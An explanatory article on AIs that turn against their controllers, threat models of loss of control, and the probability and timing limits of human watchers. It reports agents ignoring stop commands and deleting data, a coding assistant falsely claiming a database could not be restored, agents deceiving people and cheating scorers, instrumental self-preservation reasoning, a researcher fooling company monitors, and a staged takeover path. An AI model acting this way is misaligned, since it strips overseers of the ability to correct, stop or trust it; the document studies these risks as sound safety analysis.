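# AI systems that turn against their controllers, and whether a human watcher is a sufficient safeguard

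## What it means for an AI to turn on its controllers, and what the watcher is for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person observes an AI system and steps in if it misbehaves. Many laws, company policies and everyday routines rely on it. The person observing is the watcher (laws often say "overseer"), and the people and organisation entitled to direct the system, correct it and shut it down are its controllers. Most oversight practice developed for machines that break down or make mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces a different worry, that a machine might escape human control altogether, to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener in the early years of computing. This worry has become more pressing now that AI systems act on their own for long stretches, and it raises the question of whether a watcher would be enough to stop a capable system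 that acted against its controllers.

In one small case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave the AI assistant OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her inbox. Yue saw this on her phone and messaged it to stop, but it kept deleting, according to Krebs on Security (2026), a computer security news site. She had to run to the computer it was operating on, "like I was defusing a bomb". The assistant deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public AI incident monitor. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. She had tested the assistant on a small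 practice mailbox before using it on her real one, which was too large for the safeguard she had relied on.

OpenClaw is an agent, an AI system that completes a task by taking a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent more precisely as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and uses a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) to decide which actions to take, how many and in what order as it works. A customer-service agent might fetch a complaint, look up the customer's account, draft a reply, check the draft against company policy and send it. Nobody specified that sequence in advance, and the next complaint may produce a different one, so the watcher has no script to compare the agent's actions with.

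An agent's bad action may do damage before anyone can intervene, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until somebody relies on it. An agent can also do a lot of damage, because one like OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's files, accounts and messages.

### Malfunction, misuse, misalignment and resistance

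The title of the OECD entry calls Yue's agent "rogue", while the text describes a malfunction. People often use such words interchangeably for four different things.

In a malfunction, the system fails at its task and causes harm it did not aim to cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a blackout.

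In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, for instance to help attack critical infrastructure, and the system may work flawlessly throughout. Krebs on Security describes a case in which an attacker planted an instruction where a coding assistant would read it, and thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had not asked for. Krebs calls those copies rogue too, although the hostile intent was the attacker's.

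Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its controllers intend. In the textbook example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate the game well, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Sometimes the goal itself is at fault because developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making those answers right more often.

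The border between malfunction and misalignment is blurry. The international report defines misalignment by behaviour, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Shah and colleagues reserve the word for harm that the system causes "knowingly", but concede that their notion of knowing is very broad and includes biases a model has merely absorbed in training. A rough practical test is whether the system errs consistently in the same direction. The game agent repeatedly headed for the same wrong place, which we would not expect from a simple breakdown.

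Resistance to correction goes further than misalignment. A system that resists might give its controllers false information, conceal what it has done or obstruct a shutdown. A misaligned system need not do any of this, and the agent in the coin game would have let anybody switch it off. Resistance can arise by accident in training, but a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 notes that people could also deliberately design a system to be difficult to control. An AI turns on its controllers, and is called a rogue AI, when it pursues its own course against their wishes and resists or evades correction.

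Saying that an AI turns on its controllers describes its behaviour and doesn't imply that it hates them or is conscious. The international report defines the relevant capabilities, including deception, only by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2025 that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

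Real events mix these categories. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that enlists a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which combines misalignment and misuse. The categories can also look the same to a watcher in the first minutes. Yue's agent carried on after she had told it to stop, and from her phone she could hardly have told whether it was failing to process her messages or defying them. A malfunctioning agent leaves the logs and the power supply alone, so a watcher who reaches the machine can rely on them, but the watcher may not be able to rely on either if the agent is resisting.

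Turning on one's controllers also differs from loss of control, in which an AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. AI systems may actively undermine the measures that constrain them, or people may passively cede control. Lesser losses of control are far more common. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. For example, Yue temporarily lost control of her mailbox but kept control of her computer.

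### Where the person stands

Organisations place the watcher at different points in the work. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked this way by default, asking its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, as people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests inattention but doesn't prove it, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through, which is what matters. Anthropic has since given users on several of its plans a default mode in which the agent works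 for longer without interruption. It reports that this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. Users seem to move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by Anthropic of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often when something looked unusual, and the heaviest users let the agent run for more than forty minutes at a stretch. That could be good supervision, with attention going where it is needed, but the agent may also take many more steps before the person checks on it.

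Speed and understanding both limit what a human can supervise. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that no one could supervise a car's fuel injection in real time. They say much the same about language models that change the code of complex software, because even its developers often do not understand what a change will do.

In review after the fact, the watcher checks actions only once they have happened. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment the next morning can often reverse it, and can still learn from it. The method works when someone can undo the harm without excessive expense or disruption, so Manheim and Homewood judge it insufficient for preventing loss of control.

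All live supervision ultimately depends on an off switch, meaning any way for a person to halt a system, such as a command or cutting its access or power. Yue's commands failed, but she could stop the system through her access to the machine. Some switches are automatic. Stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Some systems are dangerous to switch off. John McDermid's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019) gives the example of an autonomous ship, which may have to keep operating for days until it reaches port. Stopping such a system has to mean bringing it to a safe state, and the watcher depends on the system in doubt to do that.

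### Why organisations rely on a watcher

One reason to have a human watcher is accountability, because a named watcher gives the public someone to question. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, complains in Ahmed's report about companies that explain a failure by saying "the algorithm did it".

Another reason to have a human watcher is judgement. Engineers can build automatic limits only for situations they can specify in advance, so someone has to decide the rest case by case. Many people hope that a human will handle unusual or ethical cases better than a machine. Adding a person to a finished system also costs less than redesigning it, and requires no scientific advance. Finally, laws such as the European Union's AI Act require that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

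None of these reasons shows that the watcher can stop anything. A person can take the blame for a system, satisfy a regulation and cost very little while having no influence over what the system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of this illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out the irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because it promises better decisions than their experts make, then appoint those same experts to catch its errors.

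### Seven conditions

A watcher is a sufficient safeguard only if all of the following hold:

1. The person notices the problem.
2. The person understands it.
3. The person decides to act.
4. The person has the authority to act.
5. The person has a working means of stopping the system.
6. The person acts before serious harm occurs.
7. Nothing and nobody has deceived, pressured or bypassed the person.

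Most of the list summarizes what oversight researchers already agree on. Sterz and colleagues require an effective overseer to have causal power, adequate knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A stop button that does nothing fails their test, as does a job too dull for any normal person to stay focused on. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into more detailed steps: the relevant signs must be available, and the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs permission, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. McDermid adds time as a further requirement.

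Deception deserves its own heading, although neither of the two longer frameworks gives it one and it could be treated as a way of failing to notice or to understand. A deceived watcher cannot tell that supervision has failed, because they believe all is well and have, as far as they can tell, checked. McDermid's remedy is information that does not come from the system under supervision. A judge who receives a sentencing recommendation from a machine, for example, still has the case law. A watcher who knows an agent's work only through the agent's own account has no such independent source, and may end up, in McDermid's description, simply clicking "OK".

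A watcher needs all seven conditions, so modest weaknesses in each add up. As an illustration, if each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would hold together only about 70% of the time.

Yue, an expert watching her own agent, met most of these conditions. She noticed what it was doing at once, understood it, wanted to stop it and had every right to, and there is no sign that the agent misled her. But she couldn't stop it from her phone, and by the time she found a way that worked, the emails were gone.

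### Sufficient for what

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective when he or she is effective enough for the context, so the same conduct can pass in one setting and fail in another, but they don't say how much is enough. Manheim and Homewood say that whoever develops or deploys the system must argue that the supervision is adequate to the particular risk. Stating that a human is in the loop does not show that the supervision is adequate.

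The stakes depend largely on where people deploy the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that matter: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A watcher who stops 99 of every 100 dangerous actions has a good record if the worst outcome is a lost mailbox, but not if each action could kill thousands of people, because one in every hundred would still get through.

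People also can't tune a safeguard against catastrophe in the usual way, by letting it fail a few times and correcting it. Shah and colleagues make this point about severe harms in general and apply it to their own company's plans. Because supervision gets harder as a system's abilities outgrow its overseer's, their approach for sufficiently powerful systems does not rely purely on human overseers and uses AI to help supervise.

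## How control could be lost and what could follow

To safety researchers, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how some harm could occur. Four threat models dominate the discussion of rogue AI. An AI might cooperate with its controllers until it is strong enough to do without them. AI agents might set up a hidden operation inside the company that built them. An AI might copy itself to computers that its makers cannot reach. Or people might gradually hand over so much to an AI system that they depend on it too heavily to switch it off. A human watcher would have a different role in each scenario, and in some would see nothing wrong.

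All but the last of these require an AI that works against its controllers even though nobody built it to do so. The usual explanation of how that could happen predates today's AI systems.

### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). It applies to a system that chooses its actions by working out which will best achieve some goal. Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess. It can't win games once it is unplugged, so staying switched on helps it to win, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Such a system also has reason to acquire money, computing power and access to other systems, because these are useful for almost any goal. It has reason to keep its goal from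 being changed too, because it would stop working towards the old goal if someone gave it a new one. Bostrom called these instrumental goals, meaning that a system pursues them as means to something else. Systems with very different final goals would tend to share them.

If this is right, a harmless goal is no protection. A system built to cure a disease and one built to make money would both have a reason to prevent interference and to hide their activity from anyone who might interfere.

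The conclusion depends on the opening assumption, though. It applies to systems that plan towards a goal over a long enough period for their own survival to matter. Developers train a language model on text and then reward some kinds of answer over others, rather than writing a goal into it. The result may be closer to a bundle of learned habits, one of which could be stopping when told to. The agent in the coin game had learned the wrong goal but did nothing to protect it.

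The evidence so far partly supports this objection. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has collected incidents from companies' reports and its own tests. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, similarly judged that the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 were focused on the task at hand and had no broader goal.

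A task is also a kind of goal, however. These agents obtained access that nobody had given them because it helped with the task, which is Omohundro's reasoning on a small scale. It is unclear whether longer and vaguer tasks would produce larger instrumental goals. In *The Problem*, a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) think it very likely that AI smarter than humans would be goal-oriented and pursue the wrong goals. There is also some evidence of agents looking beyond their own tasks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to help a larger group of agents cheat.

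### The treacherous turn

Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a change in how an AI system behaves as it grows stronger. In this scenario, the system has a goal that its controllers would reject if they knew of it. While it is weak, it serves that goal best by cooperating, because open resistance would only lead them to correct it or shut it down. Its good behaviour then earns it more trust, wider access and perhaps more computing power. Once its controllers can no longer stop it, it has nothing more to gain by cooperating, and it turns against them.

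In this scenario, a human watches the system throughout testing and daily use and sees a helpful machine. This clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an aligned system and a misaligned system waiting for its chance would both behave perfectly, a year of perfect behaviour leaves the watcher as unsure as before. Real systems slip, which helps. Suppose that a misaligned system revealed itself on one day in a hundred, and that the watcher caught every slip. It would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 days undetected, so 300 clean days would be strong evidence that the system was safe. But the watcher has no way to learn how often a misaligned system would slip by observing a system that has never slipped.

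A watcher may be able to see signs other than the behaviour itself. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists signs of what researchers call scheming, in which a model covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned. They include missing or inconsistent records of the model's reasoning, invented justifications, and conduct in real use that differs from conduct in tests. A watcher would miss the first two if they saw only finished work, and the third if they saw only tests or only real use.

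A treacherous turn is also difficult for the AI. It has to judge when it is strong enough, because moving too early gives its controllers a warning and a chance to respond. It also needs strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to anticipate an adversary, and METR found in early 2026 that agents were markedly weaker at these than at programming. A later section covers directly relevant experiments on whether models behave differently when they believe someone is watching.

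### A rogue deployment inside an AI company

AI companies use their newest models themselves, often long before anyone outside can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise at this stage. A misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training or start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

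Such a deployment would begin with agents that already had legitimate access to the company's computers. They would start further agents without any employee's request, use computing power in ways the company did not notice, and hide the activity as it grew. The watchers, made up of engineers, security staff and their automated monitors, would be looking for a few unauthorised agents among a great many authorised ones doing similar work. The only sign might be computing time with no assigned owner or an unusual request for permissions.

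The most detailed outside study of this threat is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored them. METR then assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

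On means, the agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. On motive, METR pointed to the deception and overreach it had found on hard tasks. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR reports that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The most advanced models at the time relied on written reasoning for anything hard, so a real rogue agent would have had to leave such notes where a monitor could read them.

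METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is reassuring about a company that is already suspicious and puts its best people on the problem, but much less so about a person doing routine monitoring, who has to become suspicious before any investigation can start.

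METR acknowledges weaknesses in the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public hearing of it. Companies could redact their private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies and admits that this affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

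The finding will also become outdated quickly, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026, but no second edition had appeared by early December. The closest substitute, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a single company and a narrower question. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

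### An AI that spreads beyond its makers' computers

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. In what researchers call rogue replication, an AI that obtained a copy of its own weights could in principle move to outside computers, find a way to pay for them, and run further copies to replace any that people shut down.

A watcher at the company has one good chance to stop an AI from escaping, while it is copying itself out. IST lists unexpected network connections and attempts to move data out among the signs that a monitor can detect. After that, the watcher may still see the original system working normally. Hosting companies, banks and victims might notice the copies, but none of them is responsible for supervising the AI or knows what it normally does, and each can shut off only part of it. If a developer has published a model's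 weights for anyone to download, the model doesn't need to escape, because the developer never controlled the downloaded copies.

Developers have mostly argued that their models are not capable of this. The blogger miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, gives the example of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and forty minutes, which METR judged well below what rogue replication would require. Models have improved quickly since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models' AI research abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The argument that models are incapable is therefore weaker than it was a year earlier, although a better score would not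 prove that a model could replicate. The tests consist largely of software problems with checkable answers, whereas an escaped AI would have to earn or steal money, and keep doing so while people hunted for it.

### Gradual handover

The fourth route to losing control is dependence on AI, which requires no escape or plot. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to find and repair security flaws as fast as other people's AI can discover them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that AI has made faster and subtler, and police may need it to defend against intelligent drones. Each step towards dependence makes sense to the people taking it, and Cotra expects every country's military to end up wholly dependent on AI for defence against other countries' AI.

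The watcher in this world may have a clear view, full authority and an off switch that works, but using the switch could do serious harm. The autonomous ship that must stay under way until it reaches port poses the same problem on a small scale, but a country whose defences run on AI has no equivalent point at which it can safely switch the AI off. There may also be no alarming event to react to for a long time. IST's *Q&A* (2026) on its loss-of-control research borrows Ernest Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "gradually, and then suddenly", and says obvious warning signs are unlikely.

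IST gives a less dramatic example of harm that nobody notices. An AI that distributes humanitarian aid learns to favour whatever is easy to measure, such as speed of delivery, and so neglects the people who are hardest to reach. The human watcher sees fast deliveries and doesn't notice the neglect. In a country with few auditors and little independent checking, this could go on for a long time, and the people harmed would be those least able to complain.

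Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for such risks, call the end point a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems have, or could get, enough access, resources and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction. Solving the alignment problem alone would therefore not make the state safe, because no one can guarantee in advance that a complex system will never malfunction. Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that society would avoid a loss-of-control threat for ever.

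### Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to control of a state

These threats can feed one another, and Ajeya Cotra has described how. She studies loss-of-control threats at METR, as Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, notes in introducing an interview with her, and she helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Her account of where such behaviour might lead, which she presents as a personal view, has five steps:

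1. Agents establish a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that might expose it.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group and try to make sure that these share its interests.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls its operations and the development of future models.
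5. Governments and militaries have by then come to depend on the company's systems, which makes it possible to seize "hard power", meaning physical force.

In late August 2026, Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to start a hidden deployment, the first step, within six months. She did not predict a takeover by early 2027. She wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known half a year earlier.

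The first two steps need a motive that current agents have not clearly shown. Cotra acknowledges that the agents in the attack were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have. The third step is also doubtful, because a company trains its next model separately, and that model might have no interest in protecting the hidden group and might report it. Cotra's path requires either that similar training gives successive models compatible goals or that the group manages to interfere with the training.

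The last step has attracted the most detailed criticism. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, considers whether an AI could gain hard power by taking over existing weapons, building its own, or persuading or threatening commanders into standing down. Steckler thinks each is much harder than the scenarios suggest. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its military equipment by hand, behind locked gates and away from the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says that a swarm of agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Militaries also modernise slowly, and the US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks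 until 2019.

Governments might also act before an AI company became that powerful. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) considers a different danger, that a few people use obedient AI to take control of humanity's future. nonplus gives only about 8% to routes led by the head of an AI company, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A hidden group of agents would be harder to spot than an ambitious chief executive, but the company's growing power would be just as visible.

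Cotra's partial answer is that if AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability. The leading company might then develop weapons that threaten even the US military, without the military having handed anything over. Steckler replies that factories and weapons take substantial time to build, and people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

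Steckler also argues that each additional step the scenario requires makes it less likely. Five steps that each had an even chance would all happen only about 3% of the time if they were independent, but they aren't. An AI able to deceive a company's security staff for a year is more likely than most to succeed at the steps that follow, so the true probability of such a chain would be higher than multiplying the separate odds suggests.

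The path could end badly even without some of its steps. If misaligned systems controlled a leading AI company, that would be a disaster even if they never commanded an army. And if people openly gave misaligned systems the same responsibilities, those systems would not need to begin with a hidden deployment. The fourth step is the hardest to do without, because a hidden deployment remains a serious security breach at one company as long as people keep doing the important work and checking it.

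### From deleted files to extinction

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps with great sacrifices. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

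Incidents of the lowest degree have already happened. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. According to IST, it then created more than 4,000 fake user records and delayed the recovery by falsely claiming that no one could restore the data. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues point out that it fits the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't fit the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, under which there must be no clear path to regaining control.

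To find the more severe degrees of loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The other four involve a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated damage ranges from $30 billion to $550 trillion, far above the roughly $1.4 billion at which the researchers separate a deviation from anything worse. They adapted that threshold from a US government assessment of national risks. There is little to learn from between these disasters and deviations like the database case.

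Money is a poor measure of reversibility, however. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so a huge disaster that ends quickly can look the same on their chart as a smaller one that never ends. They also left out the case in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, because it was too uncertain to fit their method. A gradual handover of control might lead to that outcome, and the economy could still be thriving.

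IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs as well as harm. At Level 0 there are no signs. At Level 1 they appear only in research, at Level 2 as isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3 as a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the means of control have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm. IST put the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2.

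This scale suits a government that wants to know whether trouble is spreading, but it is less useful to a watcher because a single event can belong on several levels at once. IST found three of its seven signs together in one of the summer's incidents, which is a mark of Level 4, but the incident was isolated and did no known harm. Events also may not move through the levels in order. IST expects loss of control to emerge gradually, but a successful treacherous turn would go from no visible signs straight to the top of the scale.

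### How likely experts think it is

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from improbable to nearly certain, partly because they answer different questions. Bensinger and colleagues say that if researchers use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Someone could accept that conditional claim while expecting nobody to build such a system soon. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who has called a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments. In April 2024 Hinton put the existential risk at more than 50%. His figures differ so much that it is hard to treat either as a measurement.

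Stix and colleagues do not estimate the likelihood of any of their scenarios. IST argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make governments act, but does not present that figure as a forecast. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2025 that he worried less about loss of control than about bad people getting superintelligence first, though he called loss of control "a very grave concern if it came to pass". Steckler thinks a military takeover is improbable and fears that dramatic talk of one will lead national security officials to dismiss the nearer dangers of poorly controlled AI.

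Researchers who doubt that AI will change society as fast as it improves make a more general case for expecting far less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than the technology, will limit how quickly AI transforms society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

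Kapoor and colleagues give no probability of a takeover, but their argument applies to the handover that Cotra's path depends on. A company can't leave its research to systems that do it badly, and a ministry that takes ten years to replace its software will not depend on AI soon. These obstacles protect only while they last, and Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in high-stakes work. Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up some slow institutions, such as drug testing, and do not rely on delay for safety. They call for a broad set of defences and consider the most neglected to be resilience, society's ability to withstand harm that other safeguards have failed to prevent.

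## What theory says about when a watcher is enough

Theory can show how good a watcher would have to be, but not whether a particular watcher will stop a particular AI. Probability theory is enough if the AI occasionally does something dangerous regardless of who is watching. The analysis requires game theory when the AI chooses its actions partly in response to the watcher, because it may have reasons to leave the off switch alone or to interfere with it.

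### Multiplying the seven conditions

A watcher stops a dangerous action only if all seven conditions hold. The chance of that is the chance that the watcher notices the problem, times the chance that they understand it given that they have noticed it, and so on down the list. With C₁ to C₇ standing for the conditions:

P(stop) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ given C₁) × … × P(C₇ given C₁ to C₆)

If each step has a 95% chance of working when the earlier steps have worked, the chance that all of them work is 90% for two steps, 81% for four and 70% for seven. For all seven to work 95% of the time, each would need about a 99.3% chance.

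The word "given" matters because, if we knew only that each condition by itself holds on 95% of occasions, the chain could work anywhere from 65% to 95% of the time. It would work 95% of the time if all the failures fell on the same occasions, such as nights when the watcher was ill. It would work only 65% of the time if no two failures ever coincided, because each condition would then spoil a different 5% of occasions.

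*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checking in the US food assistance programme as a chain of two steps. An AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and a human reviewer corrects 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed. Whichever step was made perfect, 21 jurisdictions reached their target through AI-flagged review alone. But perfect flagging did not help with the kinds of error that the AI could not detect.

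A product of probabilities also can't exceed its smallest factor. A watcher with a 20% chance of having a working switch and a 95% chance of meeting each of the other six conditions would succeed about 15% of the time. Perfecting the other six would only raise that to 20%. Yue's expertise didn't save her emails because she had no working switch on her phone.

All these figures are averages over ordinary occasions. An AI planning a treacherous turn could wait until the chain was weakest, and the watcher's average performance would then be a poor guide.

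### Ten thousand actions a day

A watcher who is likely to stop any given dangerous action can still miss many over time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous. That is one dangerous action every ten days, or about 36 a year. A watcher who catches 70% of them misses about 11 a year.

A second watcher, equally good and fully independent, would catch 70% of those 11 and leave about 3. But two people in the same organisation tend to read the same logs and have the same training. If half of each watcher's misses have a shared cause, such as a log that omits certain actions, both will miss those five or six actions every year and about one more by coincidence, so about 6 get through. The shared misses are correlated failures, in which two safeguards fail at once for the same reason. A third or even a tenth watcher who relied on the same log wouldn't catch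 them either.

A watcher who wrongly suspects 1% of harmless actions would also raise 100 false alarms a day, or about 1,000 for each dangerous action. Investigating them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours a day. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) works through the same problem in the search for signals from alien civilisations, also with one alien signal in 100,000. The detector in its example correctly identifies 99.9% of alien signals and 99.9% of natural ones, but only about 1% of the signals it flags as alien are alien.

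A watcher could catch every dangerous action by stopping everything, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The paper models the evidence about each action as a noisy measurement, and the checker raises an alarm when the measurement passes a threshold. In such a model, our watcher could catch 90% of dangerous actions instead of 70% by lowering the threshold, but the false alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 6%. Catching 99% would raise it to about 30%, or 3,000 false alarms a day. Catching more dangerous actions without more false alarms requires better evidence, which in the model can come from a more skilled person, more inspection steps or a better automated checker.

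Adding a second, independent watcher doesn't remove this trade-off. If either watcher can raise the alarm, false alarms nearly double. If both have to agree, false alarms fall to about one a day, but the pair catches only 49% of dangerous actions, fewer than one watcher alone.

The number of false alarms may also affect the watcher's judgement. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions affect how an overseer interprets a warning sign. A watcher who has annoyed colleagues by stopping their work for each of the last thousand alarms, all of them false, has good reason to want more evidence before stopping it again.

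Whether 11 misses a year is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss can cause. If one in a thousand misses led to a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1% a year and 10% over a decade.

### The time condition

The watcher must also be fast enough:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until irreversible harm

An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day acts about every nine seconds. If a watcher needs two minutes to notice a problem, three to decide what to do and one to reach the switch, the agent will take about 40 more actions before the watcher can stop it. This delay hardly matters if the agent is drafting emails, but it might matter a great deal if the agent is deleting backups.

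These times vary from one occasion to the next, so an average is not enough. A watcher who has ten minutes to respond and usually takes six will fail one time in five if one response in five takes fifteen minutes. Many ways of making the watcher more accurate, such as waiting for more evidence or asking a colleague to confirm, also slow the response. A real alarm may also have to wait behind several false ones.

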